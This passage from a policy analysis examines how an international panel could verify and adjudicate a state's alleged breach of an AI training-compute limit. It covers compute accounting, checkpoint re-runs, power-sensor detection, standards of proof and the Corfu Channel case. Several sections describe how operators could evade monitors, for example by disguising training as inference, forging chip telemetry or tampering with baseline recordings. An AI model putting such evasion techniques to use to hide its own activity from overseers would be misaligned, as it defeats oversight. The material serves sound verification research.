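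A and B could instead meet at fixed intervals to update the text. In *Balancing Sovereignty and Cooperation*, Biffi (2025) uses the term "deferred contracting" for this kind of arrangement, in which states accept vague commitments first and settle the content later. Renegotiation works best before a case arises, when neither side knows which of them a new rule will favour. It is much less useful in a live dispute. In Maggi and Staiger's model, any policy change at that stage that helps one government hurts the other, so they cannot agree on one without some form of payment. A and B would also need a rule for the time between meetings, which in the worked example would be either the ban or free choice.

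The agreement could also give one party the right to decide. If B decides, the result is free choice, worth −0.2. If A has a veto and gains nothing from B's runs, it can forbid them all, which gives 0. If the parties can make payments and A can tell which runs are harmless, B could buy permission for each harmless run at a price below 1. B would not buy permission for a harmful run, because A would want at least 4. All the harmless runs and none of the harmful ones would then go ahead, for a value of 0.7, which is better than the 0.6 a perfect body achieves after its fee.

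Economists call such a veto a property rule, because one side holds a right that the other can obtain only by agreement. Under a liability rule, a party may depart from its commitment without permission as long as it pays damages. Both rules depend on governments compensating one another, which governments do badly. Maggi notes that in trade, a government typically obtains compensation by raising its own tariffs, which wastes some of the value. He and Staiger found that property rules tend to be preferable when compensation is very wasteful.

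### Settling before or after a ruling

The prospect of a ruling also affects what the parties can negotiate. Maggi and Staiger (2018), in *Trade Disputes and Settlement*, model governments that can settle early, or obtain a ruling and then either follow it or agree on something else. Staiger's slides present an earlier version, which assumes contracts are perfectly enforceable.

Governments may depart from a ruling by mutual consent when the court has made a large mistake. In one example from the slides, protection costs the exporter $100 million. The court estimates that protection is worth only $90 million to the importer and rules for open trade. The exporter would give up its victory for anything above $100 million. If each dollar of compensation wastes 20 cents (a figure added here for illustration), the importer can afford the deal only if protection is really worth more than $120 million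 to it. At $130 million, the two could agree on protection and a payment of, for example, $104 million. At $110 million, the ruling would still be mistaken, but compensating the exporter would waste more than $20 million to correct a $10 million mistake.

Governments may settle before a ruling because they fear such mistakes. Maggi and Staiger suggest other reasons in their earlier paper. Consultations can clear up a suspicion about the facts, or show both sides how the court is likely to rule. If a government can afford to litigate only a few cases, its opponent may also withdraw the weakest measures once that government complains. Early settlement is common. Maggi and Staiger cite research by Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt in which about half of WTO disputes ended in consultations and about two-thirds ended before a ruling.

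The settlement model predicts fewer deals under property rules than under liability rules, because governments should choose a property rule only when they expect the court's mistakes to be small, and small mistakes are not worth paying to correct. Staiger reports a test on 916 claims from WTO disputes between 1995 and 2009. For defendants that were not developing countries, his estimates imply early settlement of about 67% of claims under property rules and 97% under liability rules. The direction of the difference supports the model, but the rates are probably too high, because the test counts a claim as settled whenever no ruling dealt with it, and panels sometimes leave claims undecided for other reasons.

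### From tariffs to training runs

Maggi and Staiger say that a similar model could perhaps apply to other kinds of international agreement. An AI agreement would strain several of the model's assumptions, the first being that governments obey rulings. Even in trade, governments do not always accept that a court may judge them. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs that it claimed were not subject to international review (Bown 2019). Maggi and Staiger acknowledge that the WTO cannot force anyone to comply, but they suggest that a ruling can still be useful because third countries can learn from it what the two parties would have wanted and put pressure on the one that departs from it. Few third countries could put much pressure on the United States or China, though those that supply chips or chipmaking equipment might have some influence.

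Compensation would also be harder than in trade. An exporter's lost sales can be measured in money, and its government can raise tariffs by a similar amount. The harm from an AI model might be only a probability of disaster, or might fall on countries that never signed the agreement. If states cannot compensate one another, a firm prohibition works better in the trade models than a right to train and pay damages. But its advantage is clearest when the court is accurate, and without compensation states lose one way to correct the court's mistakes. States could still strike smaller bargains, such as A relaxing its controls on chip exports if B cancels a training run.

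A late ruling would matter more for AI than it does in the trade model. In that model, the importer changes its policy before any goods cross the border, so a correct ruling prevents all the harm. By the time a panel rules on a completed training run, the model exists and someone may have copied it. The worked example avoids this problem only because the body examines each run before it starts.

The assumption that everyone can see what happened is the hardest to carry over from trade to AI. Governments publish their tariffs, and exporters notice when they have to pay them. Even an unforeseen product becomes visible when its maker tries to sell it abroad, but a new training method may never be seen outside the data centre. In Maggi and Staiger's model, the court knows the circumstances of the case and is unsure only which policy is better for the parties jointly. Their results therefore apply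 better to disputes over unclear terms and unforeseen cases than to disputes over facts, and they have little bearing on a training run that B never declared.

Secrecy makes any agreement less effective, but it does not necessarily favour a ban. Suppose that in the worked example one run in five goes ahead in secret under either arrangement, and that secret runs are as likely to be harmful as any others. The value of the ban then falls from 0 to −0.04, and the value of a body that is right 80% of the time falls from 0.28 to about 0.18. The body still has to be right more than 62.5% of the time to beat the ban, because the secret runs do the same damage in both cases. However, states might well hide different runs under the two arrangements, because a ban would require them to hide every run, while a neutral body would require them to hide only the runs it was likely to forbid.

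The body's accuracy on the runs it reviews depends on its evidence as well as its judgement. With B's logs, a panel might be right about the example run nine times out of ten. If it had to infer utilisation from satellite images, it might be right only slightly more than half the time, and A and B would then be better off with the ban.

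## What evidence verification can supply

Suppose B declares only the main phase of the example run and omits the synthetic data and the reinforcement learning. A panel hearing the case would need to know whether B's declared figures are true and whether B left anything out. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise divide verification into checks on declared uses of compute and a search for undeclared ones. They point out that a state that wants to cheat will target the check that is easiest to evade, so a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part.

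The paper describes six "layers", or largely independent sets of methods: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure physical quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, uses three broader categories, which it treats as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It says that the mechanisms vary in maturity. On a natural reading of those labels, interviewing staff would be oversight-based, re-running B's training would be proof-based, and putting a power meter on B's servers would be infrastructure-based.

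### Comparing the two estimates

Inspectors can treat a training run like a set of accounts, with the work the chips could have done on one side and the work B says they did on the other. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. For the example run, it would go as follows:

1. Count the chip-hours. B ran 8,000 chips for 720 hours, which makes 5.76 million chip-hours. Electricity meters on the servers could confirm this, with cameras and seals to reveal tampering.
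2. Count the operations in the declared work. B's parameter and token counts give 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which inspectors can check against the model, the data and the code.
3. Convert those operations into chip-hours. At 50% utilisation, a chip performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the declared work needs about 4.67 million chip-hours.
4. Subtract. About 1.09 million chip-hours, or 19% of the total, have no explanation.

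The synthetic data and reinforcement learning would fill that gap almost exactly. But B can also account for the gap by claiming that its engineers achieved only 40.5% utilisation, at which the declared work takes the full 30 days. The result therefore depends on the utilisation inspectors assume in step 3. Baker and colleagues recommend a high figure, because otherwise B could work faster than assumed and use the spare time in secret. However, an honest but inefficient operator would then fail the test. They suggest basing the figure on what similar clusters achieve, and giving technical help to operators that fall short.

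Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw. The energy needed per operation varies with the type of work and the chip's temperature and age, so this estimate has its own margin of error. The estimate also includes operations that the chips repeat to save memory. If it came to 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, B could say that it did only the declared training but repeated about 70% of the forward passes. Inspectors would need to see B's code to refute that.

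Chip-hours reveal little sensitive information, and the industry already uses them for billing, but step 2 relies on B's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues think measuring chips from outside suits agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share of compute. But the example run exceeds the limit by only 4%, which is well within the likely error. Compute accounting is also still a proposal with unsolved technical problems.

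### Re-running parts of the declared work

Inspectors can check a short stretch of a training run by repeating it. If they have the parameters from the start of that stretch and the exact sequence of data, they can repeat a few steps and get the same result, apart from small rounding differences. They cannot check a training run by repeating all of it and comparing the finished models. As *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs that start from different random parameters end with different parameters, and both results are valid.

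B would therefore save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick a checkpoint at random, run the declared code on the declared data from there, and see whether they got the next checkpoint. If 100 of the record's 1,000 segments between checkpoints were false, a single check would miss the fraud 90% of the time, but 44 checks would all miss it only about 1% of the time (0.9⁴⁴). Those 44 checks would take about three weeks on 500 chips of the same kind.

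Sampling is much less effective when only one segment of the record is false. If that segment is one of 1,000, the same 44 checks would find it 4.4% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore propose adding tests that take little computation and can be applied to every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters. An operator might also fabricate checkpoints that pass a re-run. Random starting parameters and a random data order make this harder, but researchers have tested such defences only in limited experiments. A random order also cannot be used when the model generates its own training data as it goes, as in much reinforcement learning.

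Two projects from September 2026 applied the technique. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combined quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional re-runs. They report minimal extra work for the trainer in tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained so that anyone can repeat any step bit for bit on ordinary hardware. This made the core calculations several times slower than usual, and the project published all its data and code, which B would never do. The model in the example run has 50 times as many parameters as the largest that Liu and Sharma tested. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), statistical checks of this kind do not yet exist for frontier training runs.

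Re-running is easier for inference (answering users' requests), which matters because B may claim that some chips were serving customers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can reproduce a model's outputs exactly on most NVIDIA set-ups. The operator must have recorded the hardware, the software, the model's parameters, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could check a sample, however many customers B has.

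In all these checks, inspectors can only re-run work that appears in B's record, so they could confirm every segment of the main training phase and still learn nothing about the reinforcement learning.

### Chip logs, network taps and power sensors

AI chips already report their power, temperature and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to detect training. Their data covered 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised. Average accuracy was about 98%, but detection fell to 43% against the hardest disguise. The readings don't reveal the model or the data. However, B's own software collects them, so B could forge them or replay old ones.

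Chips with stronger security could sign a certificate stating which code and data they had used. Developers have released a limited version of this feature. The certificate's reliability depends on the chip's defences, and Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in comparable security features from Intel and AMD. They think a robust system might require replacing millions of chips. A chip that reliably counted its own operations would help most in settling a dispute over utilisation, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering among the technologies that do not yet exist at the standard a treaty would need.

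Network taps copy the data that passes between machines. A tap on a fast link between servers could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to record samples, and nobody has solved how to work back from that traffic to the program that produced it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes the simpler approach of placing taps only where data enters or leaves the data centre. The taps calculate a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record but does not reveal its contents. The verifier receives only the hashes. It can later pick some at random and require B to submit the original data to a sealed facility for checking. If B had misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks would catch it with 96% probability.

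This device exists only as a design, though its inventors think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It is meant to make it very hard for B to get the results of secret training out of the building through the monitored cables, but it would not stop B from training a model in secret.

Power sensing has produced the most detailed test results. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even though the disguise being tested was new to it. It caught the fourth only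 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, but adding a second test raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach with a monitor that learns only what the permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. On one H200, it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 8,000 chips would produce about 650,000 false alarms in 30 days. A rate based on one alarm is very uncertain, and a verifier could wait until many chips raised the alarm together, but the result may not scale up unchanged. The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator tampers with that recording, the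 monitor can miss hidden training with no sign that it has failed.

A single power meter for a whole site would be much simpler to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector for such a meter but uses simulated data rather than measurements from a real data centre.

Larger tests are under way. The engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s, and a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes both its failures and its successes. Estimates of how long the remaining work will take differ but are compatible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most of the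 methods they surveyed needed years of research. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Neither estimate would help a panel that had to rule on the example run in 2026.

### Looking for an undeclared run

A sensor is useless if B trains on chips that the inspectors do not know about. The evidence then has to come from supply records, pictures or people.

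| Source | Who holds the data | What it exposes | What it cannot show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with spot checks | Chip makers, owners and the verifier | How many chips a state has, and where | What the chips computed; chips that nobody registered | Inspectors could start now; remote location checks need more secure chips |
| Satellite images | States and imaging companies | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | What runs inside; disguised or scattered sites | Available |
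| Cloud-provider records | The cloud company | Customers and the chip-hours they bought | What a customer computed; work on the customer's own chips | Billing records exist; international reporting is a proposal |
| Interviews | Staff | Whatever the agreed questions cover | Anything the staff do not know or agree to hide | Used in other fields |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff | Secrets beyond the violation, if the programme has no limits | Violations by a small and loyal group | Used in other fields |
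| National intelligence | One government | Possibly far more than compliance | Often, how that government knows | In use |

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centres. Several sites can train one model together, and a hidden site may be hard to find, but only a few companies make the chips. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre, install cameras and return to check whether any had been removed. Remote checks might also confirm the location of newer chips, by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world. These remote checks fail if someone extracts the secret key that identifies a chip.

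Spot checks can show that chips are missing from a register by checking only a small share of them. Suppose B has registered a million chips and secretly moved 8,000 of them, enough for the example run. If inspectors asked to see 575 chips chosen at random, they would have a 99% chance of picking at least one missing chip. The method works only for registered chips, and the obvious gap is chips sold before the register existed. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so 8,000 chips would be about half a percent of one year's output of one product.

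Cloud companies know who rented their chips and for how long. But a customer could spread a run over several companies, each of which would see only an ordinary order, so someone would have to combine their records. A duty to report would also help a panel assign blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that a provider's failure to report a violation on its own chips may indicate that it was complicit.

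People can reveal things that no sensor picks up. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection as a verification mechanism, so that employees can credibly confirm or contradict their employers' claims. Under the programme that Baker and colleagues outline, staff could read parts of their employer's declaration in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. An engineer who had worked on B's reinforcement learning would notice at once that the declaration omitted it. The published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But a state that intended to cheat would use a smaller, more carefully chosen group, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

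When inspectors interview people, conflicting accounts can also expose a violation, even if nobody intends to reveal one. Both methods are cheap and could start quickly, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

National intelligence has the advantage of not needing B's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups ten methods by the access they require, and only the first group, "national technical means", works with little or no help from the suspected state. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But A may refuse to tell a neutral body how it obtained a report, because the explanation would expose its source. The report may still show inspectors where to look.

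### Checking a claim without seeing the secrets

Most of this evidence comes from places where B also keeps secrets unrelated to the agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers what a monitor might learn while checking a compute threshold. Chip inventories, network layouts and usage records could reveal how fast a state can mobilise computing power, which sites support national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. One cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An analyst who combines months of harmless-looking reports with satellite images and job advertisements may be able to infer a laboratory's schedule.

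Daley argues that fear of espionage creates a vicious circle between two states, A and B. B limits access, A becomes less certain that B is complying, and politicians in A demand more intrusive checks. He wants monitoring channels in which B can confirm what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. In his view, it is still conjecture that anyone can build such channels to withstand a hostile state.

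One approach is to bring the secrets to a sealed computer, rather than bringing inspectors to the secrets. Baker and colleagues call such a facility a trusted cluster. It would work roughly like this:

1. The verifier supplies and guards the computers, so B cannot rig them.
2. B controls the outer room and everything that leaves it, including cables, storage devices and radio signals.
3. B loads its checkpoints, code and data.
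4. A program that both sides have examined re-runs random segments and counts the operations.
5. Only a short answer comes out, such as "pass" or "fail".

A neutral body could supervise this process and receive the answer without seeing the model. But B might suspect that the verifier's machines contain a hidden transmitter. To reproduce B's results, the verifier might need the same type of chip B uses, and those chips could contain a hidden function that falsifies the test.

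Cryptography could in theory remove the need for a shared room. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a different way to check training, describes current proof systems as costly and difficult to deploy at scale for routine large-model training. For a case like the example run, Dong is therefore too optimistic in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an opinion piece on a Tsinghua University website, which says that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data.

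Military work is harder to accommodate, because B may refuse to put it into any shared facility. If the agreement exempted a military cluster, B could do forbidden training there. External power sensors are a possible compromise, because they can indicate that chips are training without revealing what they are training. But Kimpson's version needs recordings of the permitted work for comparison, and B might consider even those too revealing.

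A panel should also be cautious about a "pass" or "fail" answer. The program in the sealed room can give one only if someone has already defined training compute, and A and B dispute that definition in the example run. It would be better for the program to report separate totals for the main phase, the synthetic data and the reinforcement learning, so that the panel could decide which to add together. B would have to disclose how it divides its compute among the three, which competitors would like to know, but it could still keep the model and methods secret.

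### The example run

B declared a utilisation of 35%. Inspectors could check this by re-running a few segments of B's code on the same kind of chips and timing them. If utilisation reached 50%, the declared work would have taken only about 24 of the 30 days. Together with metered chip-hours, this test would come close to settling the utilisation dispute, as long as B submitted the code it had actually used. Satellite images would contribute almost nothing, and a whistleblower might know that 35% was wrong without knowing the correct figure.

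B would then have to account for nearly six days. Power sensors could show whether the chips were training during that time, but probably not how much of the work belonged to the training process. Generating synthetic data and attempting tasks in reinforcement learning are both inference, and their power readings might resemble those of ordinary service to customers. Neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp included reinforcement learning in their tests.

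If B said that the chips had been serving customers, its network records would be more useful, because answers to customers leave the building, whereas synthetic data can stay inside. Inspectors could compare the answers B says it sent with the hashes from the boundary taps, and re-run a sample of those answers. If the hashes did not match, B's explanation would fail, but the panel would still not know what the chips had been doing. It might learn that from engineers' testimony.

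Another check works even if the later training took place at a secret site. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a declared training history for every model in large-scale use. If the model that B offers to customers differs from the last checkpoint in its declared history, B must have changed it afterwards, though the difference would not show how much compute the change took.

With all this evidence, the panel might establish that B used 5 × 10²³ FLOP on reinforcement learning and the rest of its undeclared compute on synthetic data. But it could not determine from logs or witnesses whether either amount counts toward the limit. Drafters could avoid part of this problem by setting a separate limit for post-training, the training done after the main phase. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify compute thresholds. Their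 ceilings on total training compute range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and only one proposal adds a numerical ceiling for post-training, at 10²³ FLOP. B's reinforcement learning alone would be five times that ceiling, so the panel could find a breach without deciding whether synthetic data counts.

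## How much proof a finding should require

Every test inspectors could use on B's data centre sometimes misses a violation and sometimes flags a compliant run. A panel therefore needs a standard of proof, which is how probable the evidence must make a violation before the panel may find one.

### From alarm to probability

Suppose that 5% of large training runs break the limit, and that a test catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 10% of compliant runs. If the test flags B's run, the probability that B is guilty is about 32%, not 90%.

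Out of 1,000 runs, 50 break the limit and the test flags 45 of them. The other 950 comply, but the test flags 95 of those too. That makes 140 flagged runs, of which only 45 are violations.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the evidence if B violated, divided by its chance if B complied. For an alarm it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The odds of a violation start at 1 to 19, and one alarm raises them to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. A second, independent alarm multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 81 to 19, or 81%.

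A passed test has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, so it exactly cancels an alarm. The panel should therefore hear about every test, including those B passed. Ten independent tests of a compliant run would produce at least one false alarm 65% of the time, and A could present only the alarms.

The second alarm adds much less if the two tests share a source of error. In the previous section, inspectors looked for unexplained chip-hours and also estimated the number of operations from power draw. An honest developer whose chips repeat calculations to save memory could fail both tests for the same reason. Suppose that half the compliant runs that fail the first test also fail the second, instead of one in ten. After two alarms, about 40 violations and 48 compliant runs remain, so the probability of a violation is 46% instead of 81%. If the second test always gives the same result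 as the first, the probability stays at 32%.

The starting figure of 5% matters as much as the test. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991), by the game theorist Barry O'Neill, argues that relying on prior beliefs is not mere prejudice, since they may come from real experience of the other side, and that two people can therefore rationally disagree about the same evidence. If A had initially put the chance that B would cheat at 50%, one alarm would raise it to 90%. A third country that started at 1% would reach only 8%. A neutral panel also needs a starting figure, and B will object to any figure based on B's reputation.

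These calculations apply only to disputes about facts, not interpretation, but factual disputes are common. O'Neill compared a Reagan administration list of 12 alleged Soviet treaty violations with a rebuttal by the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. Six of the disagreements were about facts, two about wording, and two about both.

### Weighing the two errors

How high the probability must be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability of a violation, F the cost of a false finding and M the cost of a missed violation. If the panel finds a violation, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it finds none, the expected cost is pM. A finding is the better choice when

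(1 − p)F < pM, which means p > F / (F + M)

O'Neill gives the standard version of this rule, which assigns a separate value to each of the four outcomes (accusing or not accusing a state that violated or complied). F and M are the differences in value between the right and wrong decisions in each case.

| Cost of the errors | Probability needed | One alarm (32%) | Two independent alarms (81%) |
|---|---|---|---|
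| Equal | 50% | No finding | Finding |
| Missed violation 9 times as costly | 10% | Finding | Finding |
| Missed violation 99 times as costly | 1% | Finding | Finding |
| False finding 9 times as costly | 90% | No finding | No finding |

In the third row, where a violation could be catastrophic, the required probability of 1% is below the 5% chance that B was violating before any test. The rule therefore has the strange result that the panel would have to condemn every run it had not yet examined. B could avoid this only by passing a test, which would lower the probability to 0.6%. If A and B want that, the agreement should require a licence, so that no large run may start until inspectors have cleared it.

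They could also require less proof for an emergency measure than for a finding. Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases a verifier could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI clusters during an investigation, though they warn that this could be very expensive. A needless pause still does less harm than a false finding that releases A from the agreement. If letting a real violation continue does nine times as much harm as a needless pause, the panel should order a pause whenever the probability of a violation is above 10%. It could then pause B's run after one alarm and wait for better evidence before deciding whether B broke the agreement.

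The last row might apply if A could use a finding to justify bombing B's data centre. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) declared Iran in breach of its nuclear inspection agreement on June 12, 2025, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, according to an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in November 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and that Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. The timing does not show that the findings caused the attacks, or that the findings were wrong. But a panel ruling on B's data centre would have to consider what A might do with the ruling.

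If a mistake in either direction could lead to war or an uncontrolled AI system, F and M may be about equal, and the rule then requires only 50%. That is an uncomfortable standard for such serious mistakes. It would be better for the panel to gather more evidence and for A and B to make mistakes less harmful. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes an AI agreement in which the parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. If those consequences exclude force, F is smaller, though nothing guarantees that A will keep to them.

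### Who must prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the side with the burden has to show that its case is at least 75% likely to be true. After one alarm, A has shown a 32% chance that B violated the agreement, and B has shown a 68% chance that it complied. Neither reaches 75%, so whichever side has the burden loses.

Although A made the accusation, B holds the logs. In the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, the data centre's operator argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation to have occurred, so in practice much of the burden of proof falls on B. They admit that this argument is hard to make with most methods of classifying chip activity.

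The International Court of Justice faced a similar imbalance in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and by Britain's count 44 men died. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines there. Britain accused Albania of laying the mines, of conniving with Yugoslavia to have them laid, or at least of knowing about them.

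Britain offered no evidence for the first charge. For the second, a former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships a few days before the explosions. The Court decided that his testimony, even if true, did not prove that those ships had mined the channel, and that such a serious charge required more certainty.

The Court accepted the third charge on circumstantial evidence. Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers there in May. After the minefield was discovered, Albania protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines, and it did not investigate who had laid them. Naval experts sent to the site by the Court estimated that laying the mines had taken at least two hours. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and on a moonless night observers at one lookout post could see a small,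 blacked-out ship up to 1,900 metres away.

These two lines of evidence had different weaknesses. Judge Zoričić, who dissented, pointed out that Albania's new government had no diplomatic experience, so its odd behaviour proved little. He also noted that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather at the time. But bad weather would not explain the protests, and inexperience would not have hidden the ships, so the two lines together were stronger than if they had shared the same weakness. The Court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

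Albania's control of its waters did not shift the burden of proof. But the Court said that a victim often cannot get direct proof from territory that another state controls, so it should have more freedom to rely on inference. The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". The judgment therefore let Britain rely on less direct evidence but hardly lowered the degree of certainty required. Similarly, A could build a case against B from chip purchases, power records and staff movements. If a private company had trained the model, the data centre's location alone would not prove that B's government knew about the training.

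The Court was much less tolerant of the way Britain had obtained some of its evidence. British minesweepers had entered Albanian waters against Albania's wishes, partly to secure the mines before anyone could remove them. The Court ruled unanimously that this violated Albania's sovereignty, and warned that the most powerful states would be the ones to use a right to collect evidence this way. Yet it relied on what the minesweepers had found when it ruled against Albania. If A hacked B's servers to copy the training logs, a panel might likewise condemn the intrusion and still have to decide whether to read the logs.

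### When the accused refuses access

An adverse inference is a conclusion that evidence would have hurt the party that refuses to produce it. The Court could have drawn one against Britain, which kept certain naval orders secret, but it declined to infer anything beyond what the ships had done. Baker and colleagues take a stricter view, noting that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that an agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural breach.

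A state's refusal to admit inspectors is stronger evidence of a violation when fewer compliant states would also refuse. Suppose B's run has raised one alarm, so the probability of a violation is 32%, and 90% of violators in this position would refuse. If 45% of compliant states would also refuse, to protect military work, a refusal raises the probability to 49%. If 5% of them would, it raises the probability to 90%.

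Compliant states can have good reasons to refuse an inspection. According to the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state complies but not so much that it threatens the state's security. They find evidence for this in several cases, including Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War. B's refusal would be more informative if the panel had first offered a method of inspection that protects unrelated secrets, such as the sealed facility described earlier, because B would then have fewer innocent reasons to refuse.

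The IAEA avoids treating a refusal of access as proof of the underlying violation. Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of the bombed nuclear sites since June 2025, and has not let them into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared that year. In a report of November 13, 2026, the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. It said it was "not able to conclude" that no diversion had taken place, but did not say that Iran had diverted any of the uranium. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency considers its inability to rule out diversion a "serious proliferation concern".

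This wording separates a lack of knowledge from a finding of guilt. The distinction matters here because Iran has an explanation other than concealment, arguing that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Other governments can draw conclusions sooner. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting six days later. The board had already referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September for failing to meet its reporting obligations, a charge that does not require proof of diversion.

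### Investigating an ambiguous finding

A panel that is stuck at 32% can look for more evidence before it rules. Baker and colleagues list several steps, roughly in order of severity. The verifier starts by asking for clarification, which may resolve an innocent anomaly. If it doesn't, the verifier opens a focused investigation, applying the usual methods more intensively to the suspicious site, activity or staff. Inspectors might check more chips and interview more engineers than is practical in routine work. With B's cooperation, they could then use more intrusive methods, such as getting more information from each test or, eventually, reading B's code themselves.

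Suppose that a focused investigation would find conclusive proof in 80% of real violations and never in a compliant run. It would expose 36 violations among the 140 flagged runs in the earlier example. Nine of the remaining 104 runs would also be violations, so the probability that any given one is a violation would fall to about 9%. An investigation therefore helps even when it finds nothing, provided that inspectors had a good chance of finding proof. Investigations are also expensive and disruptive, and Baker and colleagues point out that this gives B a reason to keep better records.

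They also suggest imposing part of a penalty, or imposing it with some probability, so that a state cannot profit from a string of ambiguous violations. But in two-thirds of the runs with a single alarm, the state had complied, so a panel that imposed fines in all of them would mostly fine innocent states. These penalties therefore make more sense for a repeated pattern than for one alarm.

Ambiguous findings may also persist after the technology improves. O'Neill showed with a game-theoretic model that a better arms-control verification system can leave more ambiguity, which some Reagan administration officials wanted to minimize. In the model, one state decides whether to cheat, knowing how good the test is, and the other decides whether to accuse it.

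| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a violator | 30% | 76% |
| Flags a compliant state | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of cheating after an alarm | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of cheating after a pass | 50% | 3% |

An alarm from the improved test is much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 instead of 1.5. But the other state now cheats so rarely that an alarm leaves the observer completely undecided. The observer is still much better off, because it faces less cheating and can trust a passing result.

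O'Neill chose these numbers as illustrations, not predictions. The result also depends on the other state knowing about the improvement and responding to it. Still, a run of inconclusive cases would not by itself show that A and B had bought bad sensors.

### Yes or no, or something in between

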